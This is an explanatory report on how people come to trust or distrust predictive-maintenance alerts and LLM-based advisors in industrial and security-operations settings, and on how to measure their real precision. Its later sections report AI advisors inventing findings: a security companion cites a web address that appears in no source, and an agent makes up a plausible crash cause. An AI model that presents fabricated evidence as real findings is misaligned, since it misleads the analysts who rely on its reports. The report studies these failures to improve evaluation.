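A stated probability also changes what counts as a mistake. If a truck given a 6 percent chance of failing this week runs normally, the prediction was not wrong, since about 94 in 100 such trucks should run normally. But a technician who scores each alert as right or wrong will still count it as a false alarm, and her trust will fall much as it would with an on-off alert. To judge the percentage fairly, she has to look at many alerts with the same percentage.

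An inaccurate percentage can also mislead people. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so they can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. The same review of earlier work reports that doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI that gave confidence scores than with one that didn't, and that information about uncertainty can reduce overreliance if designers present it carefully. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI, but their participants received the correct answer after every judgement.

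### Checking the percentages

Suppose a supplier has issued 200 alerts marked "20 percent chance of failure within 30 days". If that figure is accurate and maintainers leave all 200 machines alone, about 40 should fail, though chance would usually put the number anywhere between 29 and 51. A count of 35 would therefore be consistent with the alerts, while 70 would mean that the software understates the risk. The supplier should repeat the count for alerts marked 10 percent, 40 percent and so on, because the software's accuracy can differ between levels.

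Predictions can pass this check without being useful. If an average of 1.7 percent of a fleet's trucks break down each week, a tool that gave every truck a 1.7 percent chance each week would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give technicians no reason to look at one truck before another.

Maintainers repair some of the 200 machines, which makes the count unreliable. Suppose they repair half and are fairly good at picking the worst ones.

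| | Machines | Would fail if left alone | Failures that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repaired** | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| **Left running** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 200 | 40 | 10 |

A supplier might issue 200 alerts, each correctly stating a 20 percent risk of failure. If technicians repaired 100 of the machines and ten of the others failed, the supplier would calculate a failure rate of 5 percent across all the alerts, or 10 percent if it left out the repaired machines. Either way, it would wrongly conclude that it had exaggerated the risk. If it then lowered the stated risk, technicians would let more failing machines run. The better technicians are at choosing which machines to repair, the larger this error becomes.

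Inspecting the removed parts can correct the failure count. If the workshop strips down the 100 parts and finds 30 that were about to fail, adding the ten failures gives the correct total of 40. However, a workshop can see wear but not when a part would have failed. If it recognises only 15 of the 30 and condemns no sound parts, the total is 25, or 12.5 percent, and the predicted risk again looks exaggerated. If it also condemns 15 sound parts, the two errors cancel out and the total is 40. The workshop could test how reliable its inspections are by including parts that maintainers removed on schedule, without telling the inspector which ones had an alert.

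For cheap parts whose failure harms nobody, a company can avoid the problem by choosing at random which alerts to leave alone, though an airline could not do this with a helicopter gearbox. If the company leaves 100 of the 200 machines running, about 20 should fail, and nobody has to inspect anything.

A technician can't check the accuracy of failure predictions alone. If she gets 61 alerts a year, each correctly given a 20 percent chance of failure, she could easily see anywhere from 6 to 18 failures by chance. The supplier or the fleet has to pool results across technicians and share the findings with them.

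### Explanations of why an alert appeared

An explanation shows what led the software to issue an alert, such as the sensor readings that influenced it most. In principle, this helps a maintainer reject a bad alert without losing trust in the rest. If a truck's overheating alert depends on one temperature sensor, and she knows that sensor has a loose connector, she has good reason to ignore the alert.

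Maintenance experts like explanations. Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin (2024), in *Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype*, asked nine of them, from five Canadian mines, to plan a week's work on underground vehicles. The participants were mostly supervisors, along with planning and data staff. They planned once from a preventive schedule and once with predictions of how many engine-hours each vehicle had left, each with a confidence score. Afterwards they ranked four ways of presenting a prediction:

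1. the remaining hours alone
2. the hours with a confidence score
3. the hours and score with a suggested action in plain English
4. all of this with a graph of the likely remaining life

The researchers expected participants to prefer the third version, but six of the nine ranked the fullest version first. Some preferred the graph even though they didn't entirely understand it at first glance, and two found it too hard to understand to be useful. Participants who were not supervisors tended to prefer the plain-English version.

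Seven of the nine participants also followed the system's suggestions without questioning them. The researchers had written the predictions themselves and made them reliable, so accepting them had no downside, and nobody scored the participants' schedules. The study shows which explanations planners want, but it can't show whether any of them would help a planner notice a wrong prediction.

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) had 24 chemical engineering students judge whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was healthy, starting to malfunction or failing. An automated aid gave its own estimate, which was wrong in eight of 48 cases because it used the wrong sensor data or weighted the data wrongly. Students saw the aid's weights, its if-then rules, both or neither. None of the displays had a significant effect on accuracy,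 trust, workload, confidence or speed, or on how often students correctly accepted or rejected the aid's estimate.

This is limited evidence against explanations, because each display came with only two wrong estimates per student, or 48 in all. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were about 1.4 times higher when students saw the weights, which could be chance or a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The researchers had also taught the students a full procedure for working out the answer from the sensors, so an explanation had less to add.

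The kind of explanation may matter more than whether one is given. Gentile's *Publications* summarises two later experiments, co-authored by Jamieson, in which 24 people each did a similar hydraulic task. Normative explanations, which show what is typical of a given condition, made people faster and reduced their workload. Adding contrastive explanations, which show why the aid chose one condition over another, helped people tell its correct estimates from its incorrect ones. The follow-up experiment added counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the estimate to change. These reduced false alarms but otherwise brought only minor improvements.

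Contrastive explanations follow much the same reasoning as a mechanic. When she sees a high temperature, she asks why the cause should be the water pump and not the thermostat. A list of the readings that pointed to the pump doesn't answer that. It only shows that the readings fit a failing pump, which she rarely questions because a high temperature usually does.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without bringing their trust into line with an AI's accuracy. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people diagnose anomalies with an AI of high, medium or low accuracy, each working once with explanations and once without. With explanations, people performed better, trusted the AI more and were more confident. The AI's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust. With only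 ten people at each level of accuracy, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Few such experiments have involved working operators. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) gave three experienced press-line operators in a car factory four simulated machine faults with each of two screens. One screen showed only warnings and error codes. The other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended repair. The operators' trust varied more with the first screen, and they worked harder to interpret it. Apak describes these patterns but gives no figures for accuracy or trust. Because the second screen also recommended repairs, the advice may have helped operators more than the explanation did.

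The strongest factory result comes from quality inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Some used an AI that gave only its verdict, and others used one that also highlighted the suspicious area on the image. The published version, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, reports that highlighting improved performance by 7.7 percentage points.

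When an AI highlights a possible scratch, inspectors can look at the spot and see whether it is there. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You can only verify when you know the answer*, tested how much being able to check the AI matters by giving 200 people decisions of varying difficulty. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the decisions were easy but not when they were hard. This suggests that explanations will help maintainers most with faults they can check themselves, such as a leaking hose, and least with faults they can't, such as a crack inside a gearbox.

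Highlights can also point people to the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Highlights made people faster, but the effect on errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and its highlights were.

When people can't check an explanation, they may take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust and overreliance in this way. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. If that holds for maintenance planners, the display the mining experts liked best could be a poor choice.

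Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0 percent of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. After also reading its explanation, they got 48.8 percent right, although they had become more confident during the task. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so most would have scored higher by copying its answers.

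Asking maintainers a question may work better than explaining the prediction to them. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support. Text and visual explanations did not significantly change how well people's reliance matched the AI's accuracy. Questions from the AI significantly improved that match, so that people followed more of its correct suggestions and fewer of its wrong ones. For example, a coolant alert could ask whether anyone has topped up the radiator since Monday. This would prompt the technician to check a fact that the software may not have.

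Answering a question about every alert takes time, and technicians will start clicking through them. One way to limit the burden is to adjust the help to how much the technician trusts the predictions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the finding that supporting explanations cause over-reliance, and hypothesises that they do more good than harm if people get them only when their trust is low. A workshop would need a way to tell when trust is low. The share of alerts a technician acts on is a poor guide, because it also falls when parts run out.

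### Managing alerts over their life

Adding explanations or percentages can't fix an alert that should be retired. Sindewald and colleagues at Boeing propose managing each alert from development to retirement using two measures. The alert rate is the number of alerts per flight across the fleet, and the utilisation rate is the number of alerts per flight that airlines act on. If 10,000 flights produce 20 alerts and airlines act on eight, the alert rate is 2 per 1,000 flights and the utilisation rate is 0.8 per 1,000.

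| Period | How the team recognises it | What it measures or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Burn-in | The alert is new, and airlines are still getting used to it | Whether it appears more or less often than expected |
| Optimisation | Airlines start to act on it more and send comments | How early it warns, and whether to move the processing aboard the aircraft |
| Steady state | Utilisation has settled | How well the alert prevents failures |
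| Stagnation | The alert rate or utilisation rate falls markedly | Whether to adjust the alert or retire it |
| Retirement | A design change or newer alert has replaced it, or it never performed well enough | What to record so that nobody rebuilds it |

Burn-in takes longer for rare failures because the team has to wait for enough alerts and failures to judge the predictions. Processing the data aboard the aircraft helps because full flight recordings can take a day or two to reach the ground and be analyzed. If a valve fails in that time, the mechanic will see it as a missed failure even if the prediction was correct.

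The alert rate and the utilisation rate are most informative together. If both halve, from 2 and 0.8 per 1,000 flights to 1 and 0.4, airlines are still acting on 40 percent of alerts, and a likely explanation is that fewer parts are failing. If the alert rate stays at 2 while utilisation drops to 0.3, airlines are ignoring alerts they used to act on. The alert may have got worse, for instance because the aircraft have changed since the developers trained the model, or the airlines may have lost trust in it for some other reason.

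The team decides which alerts to check first by assuming that those airlines often reject or leave to expire are poor, and that those they accept and complete are good. It calculates precision and recall only for the lowest-ranked alerts. A good alert can rank low because of gaps in the data or parts shortages. Sindewald and colleagues warn that this may also happen when an alert suits an engineer but not a maintenance controller, or looks unnecessary to an airline that has another alert for the same fault.

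Maintainers may also reject an accurate alert because of earlier distrust. An airline that spent a year chasing false valve alerts may dismiss a new and much better pump alert from the same supplier without looking into it. The team should catch this mistake if it examines the pump alert closely before retiring it. Treating acceptance as a sign of accuracy does more harm when the accepted alert is poor. Maintainers may follow such an alert because their supervisor checks that they follow the list, and replace healthy parts for years. Since the alert ranks well, nobody calculates its precision. Checking a few highly ranked alerts at random each year would catch some of these cases.

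Rejected alerts are the easiest to check, because the part stays on the aircraft and airlines can see whether it fails. If airlines reject 40 alerts about a valve and 16 of the valves fail within the next month, the alert is good and the airlines have a reason to reconsider. If only one fails, they were probably right to reject the alerts. Comparing airlines also helps. When nine accept an alert and one rejects it, the rejection is more likely to reflect that airline's history, equipment or stock of parts than a problem with the alert.

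### Feedback, practice with errors and silent trials

Technicians who follow alerts get one-sided feedback, and they need the workshop's findings to correct its effect. A useful message would give the result for the part and the record so far for that type of alert, such as "five confirmed out of ten". The count matters as much as the percentage, because one confirmed alert out of two is also 50 percent but is very weak evidence.

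The evidence on feedback comes from laboratories and hospitals. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback on correct answers allowed people to tell good chatbots from bad ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, lists performance feedback among the things that strengthened clinicians' trust in AI. Of these studies, 28 reported more trust or willingness to use the system, but only 11 reported a favourable change in clinicians' behaviour. A maintenance company that measures the effect of feedback with a trust questionnaire could therefore report success when its repairs had not changed.

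Training can give maintainers some experience of an aid's failures in advance. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people managed faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that suggested diagnoses. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later suggestions more thoroughly, although some insufficient checking remained. Merely explaining why an aid might err can lead people to trust it more than they should, as in the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues.

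A truck company could build such training from its own records. At the fleet's rates, a session with 20 past high-severity alerts should include three that came before a breakdown and 17 that didn't, along with about 11 breakdowns that had no high-severity alert. A session of only the tool's best catches would teach technicians to expect far too much. In Guo and Yang's model, if a technician's trust starts at 0.14, the tool's real precision, it should stay close to that level because she expects the false alarms, instead of starting at 0.80 and falling steeply in her first year.

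The Navy coached its sceptical crew only after a first trial with faulty algorithms. A silent trial tests the software before maintainers see its alerts. It runs on live data and sends its alerts to the developers, while maintainers work as before. Sindewald and colleagues recommend a "beta" test when an alert moves from historical data to live detection, partly because developers can fool themselves when they test on old records whose outcomes they already know. Their beta test also checks whether the people who will receive the alert can use it. A silent trial can't check this, so an alert needs both tests.

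In a fleet of 700 trucks, ten weeks of recording alerts without showing them to technicians would produce about 183 high-severity alerts, 25 of them followed by breakdowns. That would be enough to place precision between 9 and 19 percent. Technicians would still repair some of the trucks on their own judgement, which would lower measured precision, but the alerts would no longer cause repairs. If the threshold was badly set, the developers would find out before the most experienced mechanics did. This matters because early errors seem to put off skilled users most. By contrast, airlines already receive the alerts during Boeing's burn-in period.

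A silent trial needs an exception for dangerous failures. If the software predicts that a wheel bearing will seize on a passenger train, the developers can't withhold the alert to keep the trial's results clean. They should agree beforehand which predictions they will pass on.

Such a trial also reveals little about rare failures. If a gearbox fault develops once in 100,000 flying hours and the trial covers 20,000, there is only an 18 percent chance that even one such fault will occur during the trial. The trial can therefore show how often the monitor raises false alarms on healthy gearboxes, but almost certainly not how many faulty ones it would catch.

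## What this shows about AI advisors on monitoring tasks

The tools covered so far mostly give a maintainer a label, a percentage or a short prompt. Many AI advisors that companies adopted in 2025 and 2026 produce a written report instead. They use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to search records, explain what seems to be wrong and recommend an action. Some monitor machines, while others monitor software services, security logs or the actions of other AI systems. The person reading the report still has to decide whether the problem is real, usually with many more reports waiting.

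### Advisors in use

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system for industrial maintenance. Ordinary software first summarises a machine's work orders, meter readings and known ways of failing. A language model then writes an assessment and labels the machine Normal, Needs Attention or Not Enough Data. IBM tried the system on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites, and a substantial share were labelled Not Enough Data. This label solves a problem with ordinary alerts, which stay silent both when a machine is healthy and when its sensor is dead.

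The system also checks the model's label against one that fixed rules produce. The two agreed about 70 percent of the time when the model had general instructions, and about 90 percent when the instructions spelled out the rules. The agreement rate measures how well the model followed the rules, which could still be wrong about a machine. Practitioners sometimes overrode the system, mainly because they had local knowledge or operations were about to change. O'Donncha and colleagues don't report how often they did so or how many failures the system missed.

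In *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026), five engineers who were surveyed over 20 incidents accepted 82 percent of a language model's recommendations. Accepting a recommendation in a survey is easier than taking a boiler out of service, and the survey didn't establish whether the recommendations were right.

Software companies use similar advisors when an online service fails. According to *Log-Insight* (2026), engineers at first hesitated to act on a model's summaries during outages. Each report also lists its evidence, for example that one server's address appeared in 15.3 percent of error messages and in none of the successful ones. Engineers can check such a figure in the database in under 30 seconds, and they said this made the reports usable.

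The most detailed record of how people respond comes from a security operations centre, where analysts examine alerts about possible intrusions. Most alerts turn out to be harmless. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers worked as analysts at a university's centre for 14 months and built an AI companion there. The companion gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Experienced colleagues could use it during the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 alerts handled by six analysts.

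Analysts kept at least part of the companion's text in 91 percent of cases. They kept its verdict in 67 percent and its recommended action in 69 percent. How often they changed the verdict depended heavily on what the verdict was.

| Companion's verdict | Alerts | Analyst agreed | Analyst chose a less serious verdict | Analyst chose a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – | 0 |
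| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | – |

Fifteen of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as benign had the same cause, a type of web tunnel that looks suspicious but that students often set up on their own devices. The analysts knew how common these tunnels were among students, but none of the companion's data sources contained that information.

Use was voluntary, so analysts may have picked alerts they expected the companion to handle well. Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts. The researchers were also evaluating their own tool. Nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the table doesn't show how many overrides were right or whether any of the 38 alerts judged benign was a real attack.

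### What should carry over from maintenance

When real events are rarer, a larger share of any advisor's alarms are false, even if its error rates stay the same. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts, of which 225 came from a simulated attack. Their own design caught 218 of the 225 and raised 12 false alarms, so 95 percent of its alarms were correct. But 18 percent of the test alerts were attacks, and the share is far smaller in a real security operations centre, so the same error rates would produce a lower percentage there.

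The next table shows what would happen if one alert in 1,000 were an attack and the detection and false alert rates stayed the same. The second system is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks.

| System | Attacks in the test | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues' design | 18% | 95% | 8% |
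| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 93% | 1% |

The first system would still be very useful. It would pass on about 127 of 10,000 alerts, including nearly all ten attacks. But an analyst who had read the 95 percent precision figure would find that more than nine in ten of those alerts were harmless, and might conclude that the system had broken.

GPT-5 raised no false alarms in the second test, but the test included only 50 harmless alerts. A system that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless alerts has a 36 percent chance of raising no false alarms in 50. If only one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, fewer than 5 percent of the alerts that system flagged would be real. The reliability of industrial advisors is also uncertain. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes language model agents that raise and verify alarms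 for an analyst to confirm, but cautions that further tests are needed to show how robust they are in the field. If one check in 20 produced a false alarm, a plant that checked 200 healthy machines a day would get ten false alarms a day.

Obeying a warning also destroys evidence of whether it was right in these settings, though less completely than in a workshop. If an advisor blames a new software release for a rise in errors and the errors stop after the engineer withdraws it, they might have stopped anyway. But unlike a mechanic who has replaced a worn bearing, she can run the release again on a test system. Security analysts can reread the logs, but these don't always show whether a warning was right. Banstola and colleagues found seven alerts that the companion called malicious and the analyst closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the companion. Four of the others concerned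 suspicious traffic that the firewall had already blocked, and whether to call that an attack or a non-event was a matter of judgement.

The evidence that people trust a system's silence until it misses a problem is weaker, because it comes partly from laboratory experiments such as those of Dixon and Wickens. Still, the analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts but lowered 8 of the 30 malicious ones. All of these decisions may have been correct. But a closed alert often gets no further review, so a missed attack can stay hidden, whereas a truck that breaks down without an alert is noticed the same day.

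These advisors can also write an all-clear, which gives an analyst more reason to move on than the absence of an alert does. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising an agent, and these missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts. When the agent's searches found no related activity, four of the five closed at least 88 percent of the alerts for real attacks, even though an empty search may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

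Tsegai and colleagues' design requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, and has a separate agent challenge each proposed verdict. It missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts, but sent analysts 18.4 percent of all alerts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 percent for the other designs. All six designs used the same underlying model, so the difference came from how they organised the investigation.

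### What is different

A language model's output can include reasons, unlike a fault code, and fluent reasons can make a wrong conclusion convincing, as in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues. In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), a study of software crash reports, an earlier AI agent made up a plausible cause when it could not find the relevant code. The redesigned system sends those cases to a person, and false positives fell from 30 to 8 percent in one of its two workflows.

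The university's companion once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding, and the analyst found the error only by asking where the address came from.

Banstola and colleagues reduced this problem by attaching screenshots of the original sources, which the language model could not produce itself. Analysts had used the companion on only three alerts in the month before the change, and became much more willing to use it afterwards. A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but the conclusion can still be wrong. In the companion's one clear error, it found a genuine database entry for malware that the alert mentioned only as background, but reported the malware as though it were on the university's computer.

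A stated confidence level can mislead too. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tool that briefs engineers on software failures and sets its confidence label by a rule, based mainly on the share of its data queries that succeeded. The label is a useful guide to how much evidence the tool had, but an engineer could easily mistake it for the probability that the diagnosis is right, which nobody calculated.

People can learn to work around predictable errors, as Lee and See point out, but a language model can handle the same question differently on different days, and an agent that chooses its own searches may take a different route each time. The errors still have patterns, such as the tunnel alerts and the empty searches. But Tsegai and colleagues found the pattern of empty searches by analysing the agents' recorded steps on more than a thousand alerts, which an analyst with a queue of work can't do.

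Updates to an AI advisor make past experience with it less useful. The truck fleet's tool seems not to have changed in twenty months, so last year's alerts were a fair guide to this year's. The university's companion changed within four months. The researchers added the screenshots and new default instructions, analysts could choose between three language models, and more than half of the 108 alerts ran on instructions that analysts had written themselves. An analyst who learned in May which verdicts to doubt may have been using a different system by July. She can't tell whether an update fixed an old weakness or introduced a new one unless someone tests for both.

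The same advisor may also do many jobs. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 security practitioners and identified 15 uses for language models. A model's good record in summarising log files is weak evidence that it can judge intrusions, but it writes both kinds of answer in the same confident prose. People could therefore carry trust or distrust from one job to another, as false alarms on one cockpit indicator affected responses to others. The university's analysts, however, kept the companion's evidence much more often than its verdicts, so experienced people can evidently trust one ability more than another. A tool's design can also make it easier to judge abilities separately. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a system in which fixed software retrieves the technical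 evidence, and the language model only interprets requests and explains the results.

### How trust in two AI tools changed over time

None of these advisors has a study that measured users' trust repeatedly, but two studies of related tasks help to fill the gap. One followed a tool for years, and the other followed people for about ten days.

*Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) studies a tool that assigns bug reports to parts of the organisation at Ericsson, a telecoms company. The tool is a simple statistical classifier, not a language model. In 2017 it began adding suggestions to every report, but it was right only about half the time, compared with 75 to 78 percent for people. A manager set a target of 70 percent, and the company put the project on hold in 2018 when the tool fell short.

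Ericsson brought the tool back in 2019 with a narrower role. It assigned a report automatically only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, which could differ between groups. Otherwise, it only added a suggestion. It eventually assigned about 30 percent of reports automatically, with 75 percent accuracy. Some groups wanted the threshold at 98 or 99 percent. One manager accepted 50 percent because most of those reports would have reached her group anyway.

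Interviewees said that trust grew gradually, with setbacks. Runs of identical errors damaged it especially badly. One manager described a week in which the tool sent five similar new reports to the same wrong place, after which people asked why they had the tool at all. The low-level group, which worked on radio products, remained more sceptical than the others, although the tool was only slightly less accurate for it. Each mistake made more work for its engineers, because they had to investigate a misdirected report before they could pass it on. Two groups can therefore reasonably trust the same tool to different degrees, just as a repair threshold depends on costs.

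Borg and colleagues interviewed nine people, mostly once, between October 2021 and January 2022, and checked their accounts against records of 56 team meetings. The account of growing trust therefore relies largely on memory. Several of the researchers worked for Ericsson. The tracking data run from April 2019 to February 2022, and the researchers estimate that engineers resolved automatically assigned reports 21 percent faster. Reports did not go to the tool or to people at random, and those the tool was confident about may have been easier. The researchers adjusted for the tool's confidence, but few cases are comparable because confidence largely determined which reports the tool handled.

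The accuracy figure may count some wrong assignments as correct, a problem maintainers would recognise. A report counts as correctly assigned if the group that received it also resolved it, and one interviewee said that reports tend to stay with the first group that gets them. But engineers usually find out that a report isn't theirs, while a technician who replaces a healthy-looking pump may never learn whether the alert was false.

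Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, which writes and explains code. The students answered the same questions before and right after a lecture with demonstrations and a short exercise, then again after a project of about ten days. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

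| Students' own account of their trust | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Unchanged | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Falls in trust became about twice as common after longer use, but rises were still slightly more common. Average scores on all six survey questions rose over the project, though the only statistically significant rise was on whether Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. More than a third of students also wrote that using Copilot takes a competent programmer, because they had to find files or fix errors that Copilot could not. Larger tasks seem to have given students a more detailed view of what it could and couldn't do.

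The study measured attitudes, so it doesn't show whether students checked Copilot's code more carefully after their trust fell. It had no comparison group, all the students took the same course, and the instructor's decision to teach with Copilot may have seemed like an endorsement. The students also knew they were about to rate their trust, which may have made them think about it more. Students can see that a feature doesn't work when they try it, but a monitoring advisor's errors can take months to appear, so trust in the advisor may fall later, or all at once after it misses a failure.

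Long-term use can also be uneven. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a ten-month study of 45 analysts who sent GPT-4 a total of 3,090 questions. Only some kept using it, and 41 percent of the interactions were one-offs. At the university, use of the companion rose from 1.4 percent of alerts in the first four weeks to 47.9 percent in the last four. An analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Neither study measured whether the heaviest users were the best at spotting the AI's errors.

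### What to measure

The maintenance evidence and these newer cases suggest that anyone evaluating a monitoring advisor should measure:

1. its precision at the real base rate, on the live stream of cases or with test results adjusted to the live mix
2. how people respond when it raises an alert and, separately, how often they check when it is silent or gives an all-clear
3. whether overrides improve decisions, and whether people accept advice they should have overridden
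4. all of these again after several months, after each major update and after a miss

An advisor's decisions to close alerts are the hardest to test. Suppose one alert in 1,000 is an attack and the advisor wrongly closes half of them. About one closed alert in 2,000 is then a missed attack, and a team would have to recheck about 6,000 closed alerts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Planting harmless simulated attacks is more practical. Suppose the team plants 100, the advisor closes ten, and analysts reopen two of those. The team can then estimate that the advisor misses about a tenth of such attacks and that its analysts catch about a fifth of the misses. This test works only if the analysts don't know which alerts are planted, and real attacks may be harder to spot than simulated ones.

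To assess overrides, Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo some of the work. At the university, they could review the 36 alerts whose verdict the analyst changed and a sample of the 72 where the analyst agreed, without seeing the analyst's or the companion's verdict. If they sided with the analyst on 30 of the 36 and with the companion on six, the overrides would have corrected 24 more verdicts than they made wrong. Reviewing the agreed verdicts would show how many errors in the sample both had missed. An acceptance rate doesn't measure the net effect of overrides or these shared errors.

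Nobody knows when an AI advisor's first serious miss will come, so a team that wants to measure its effect needs to log checks, overrides and the advisor's version from the first day. Otherwise it will have nothing to compare with when it looks at whether people have started to doubt the all-clears, or have stopped believing the alerts as well.
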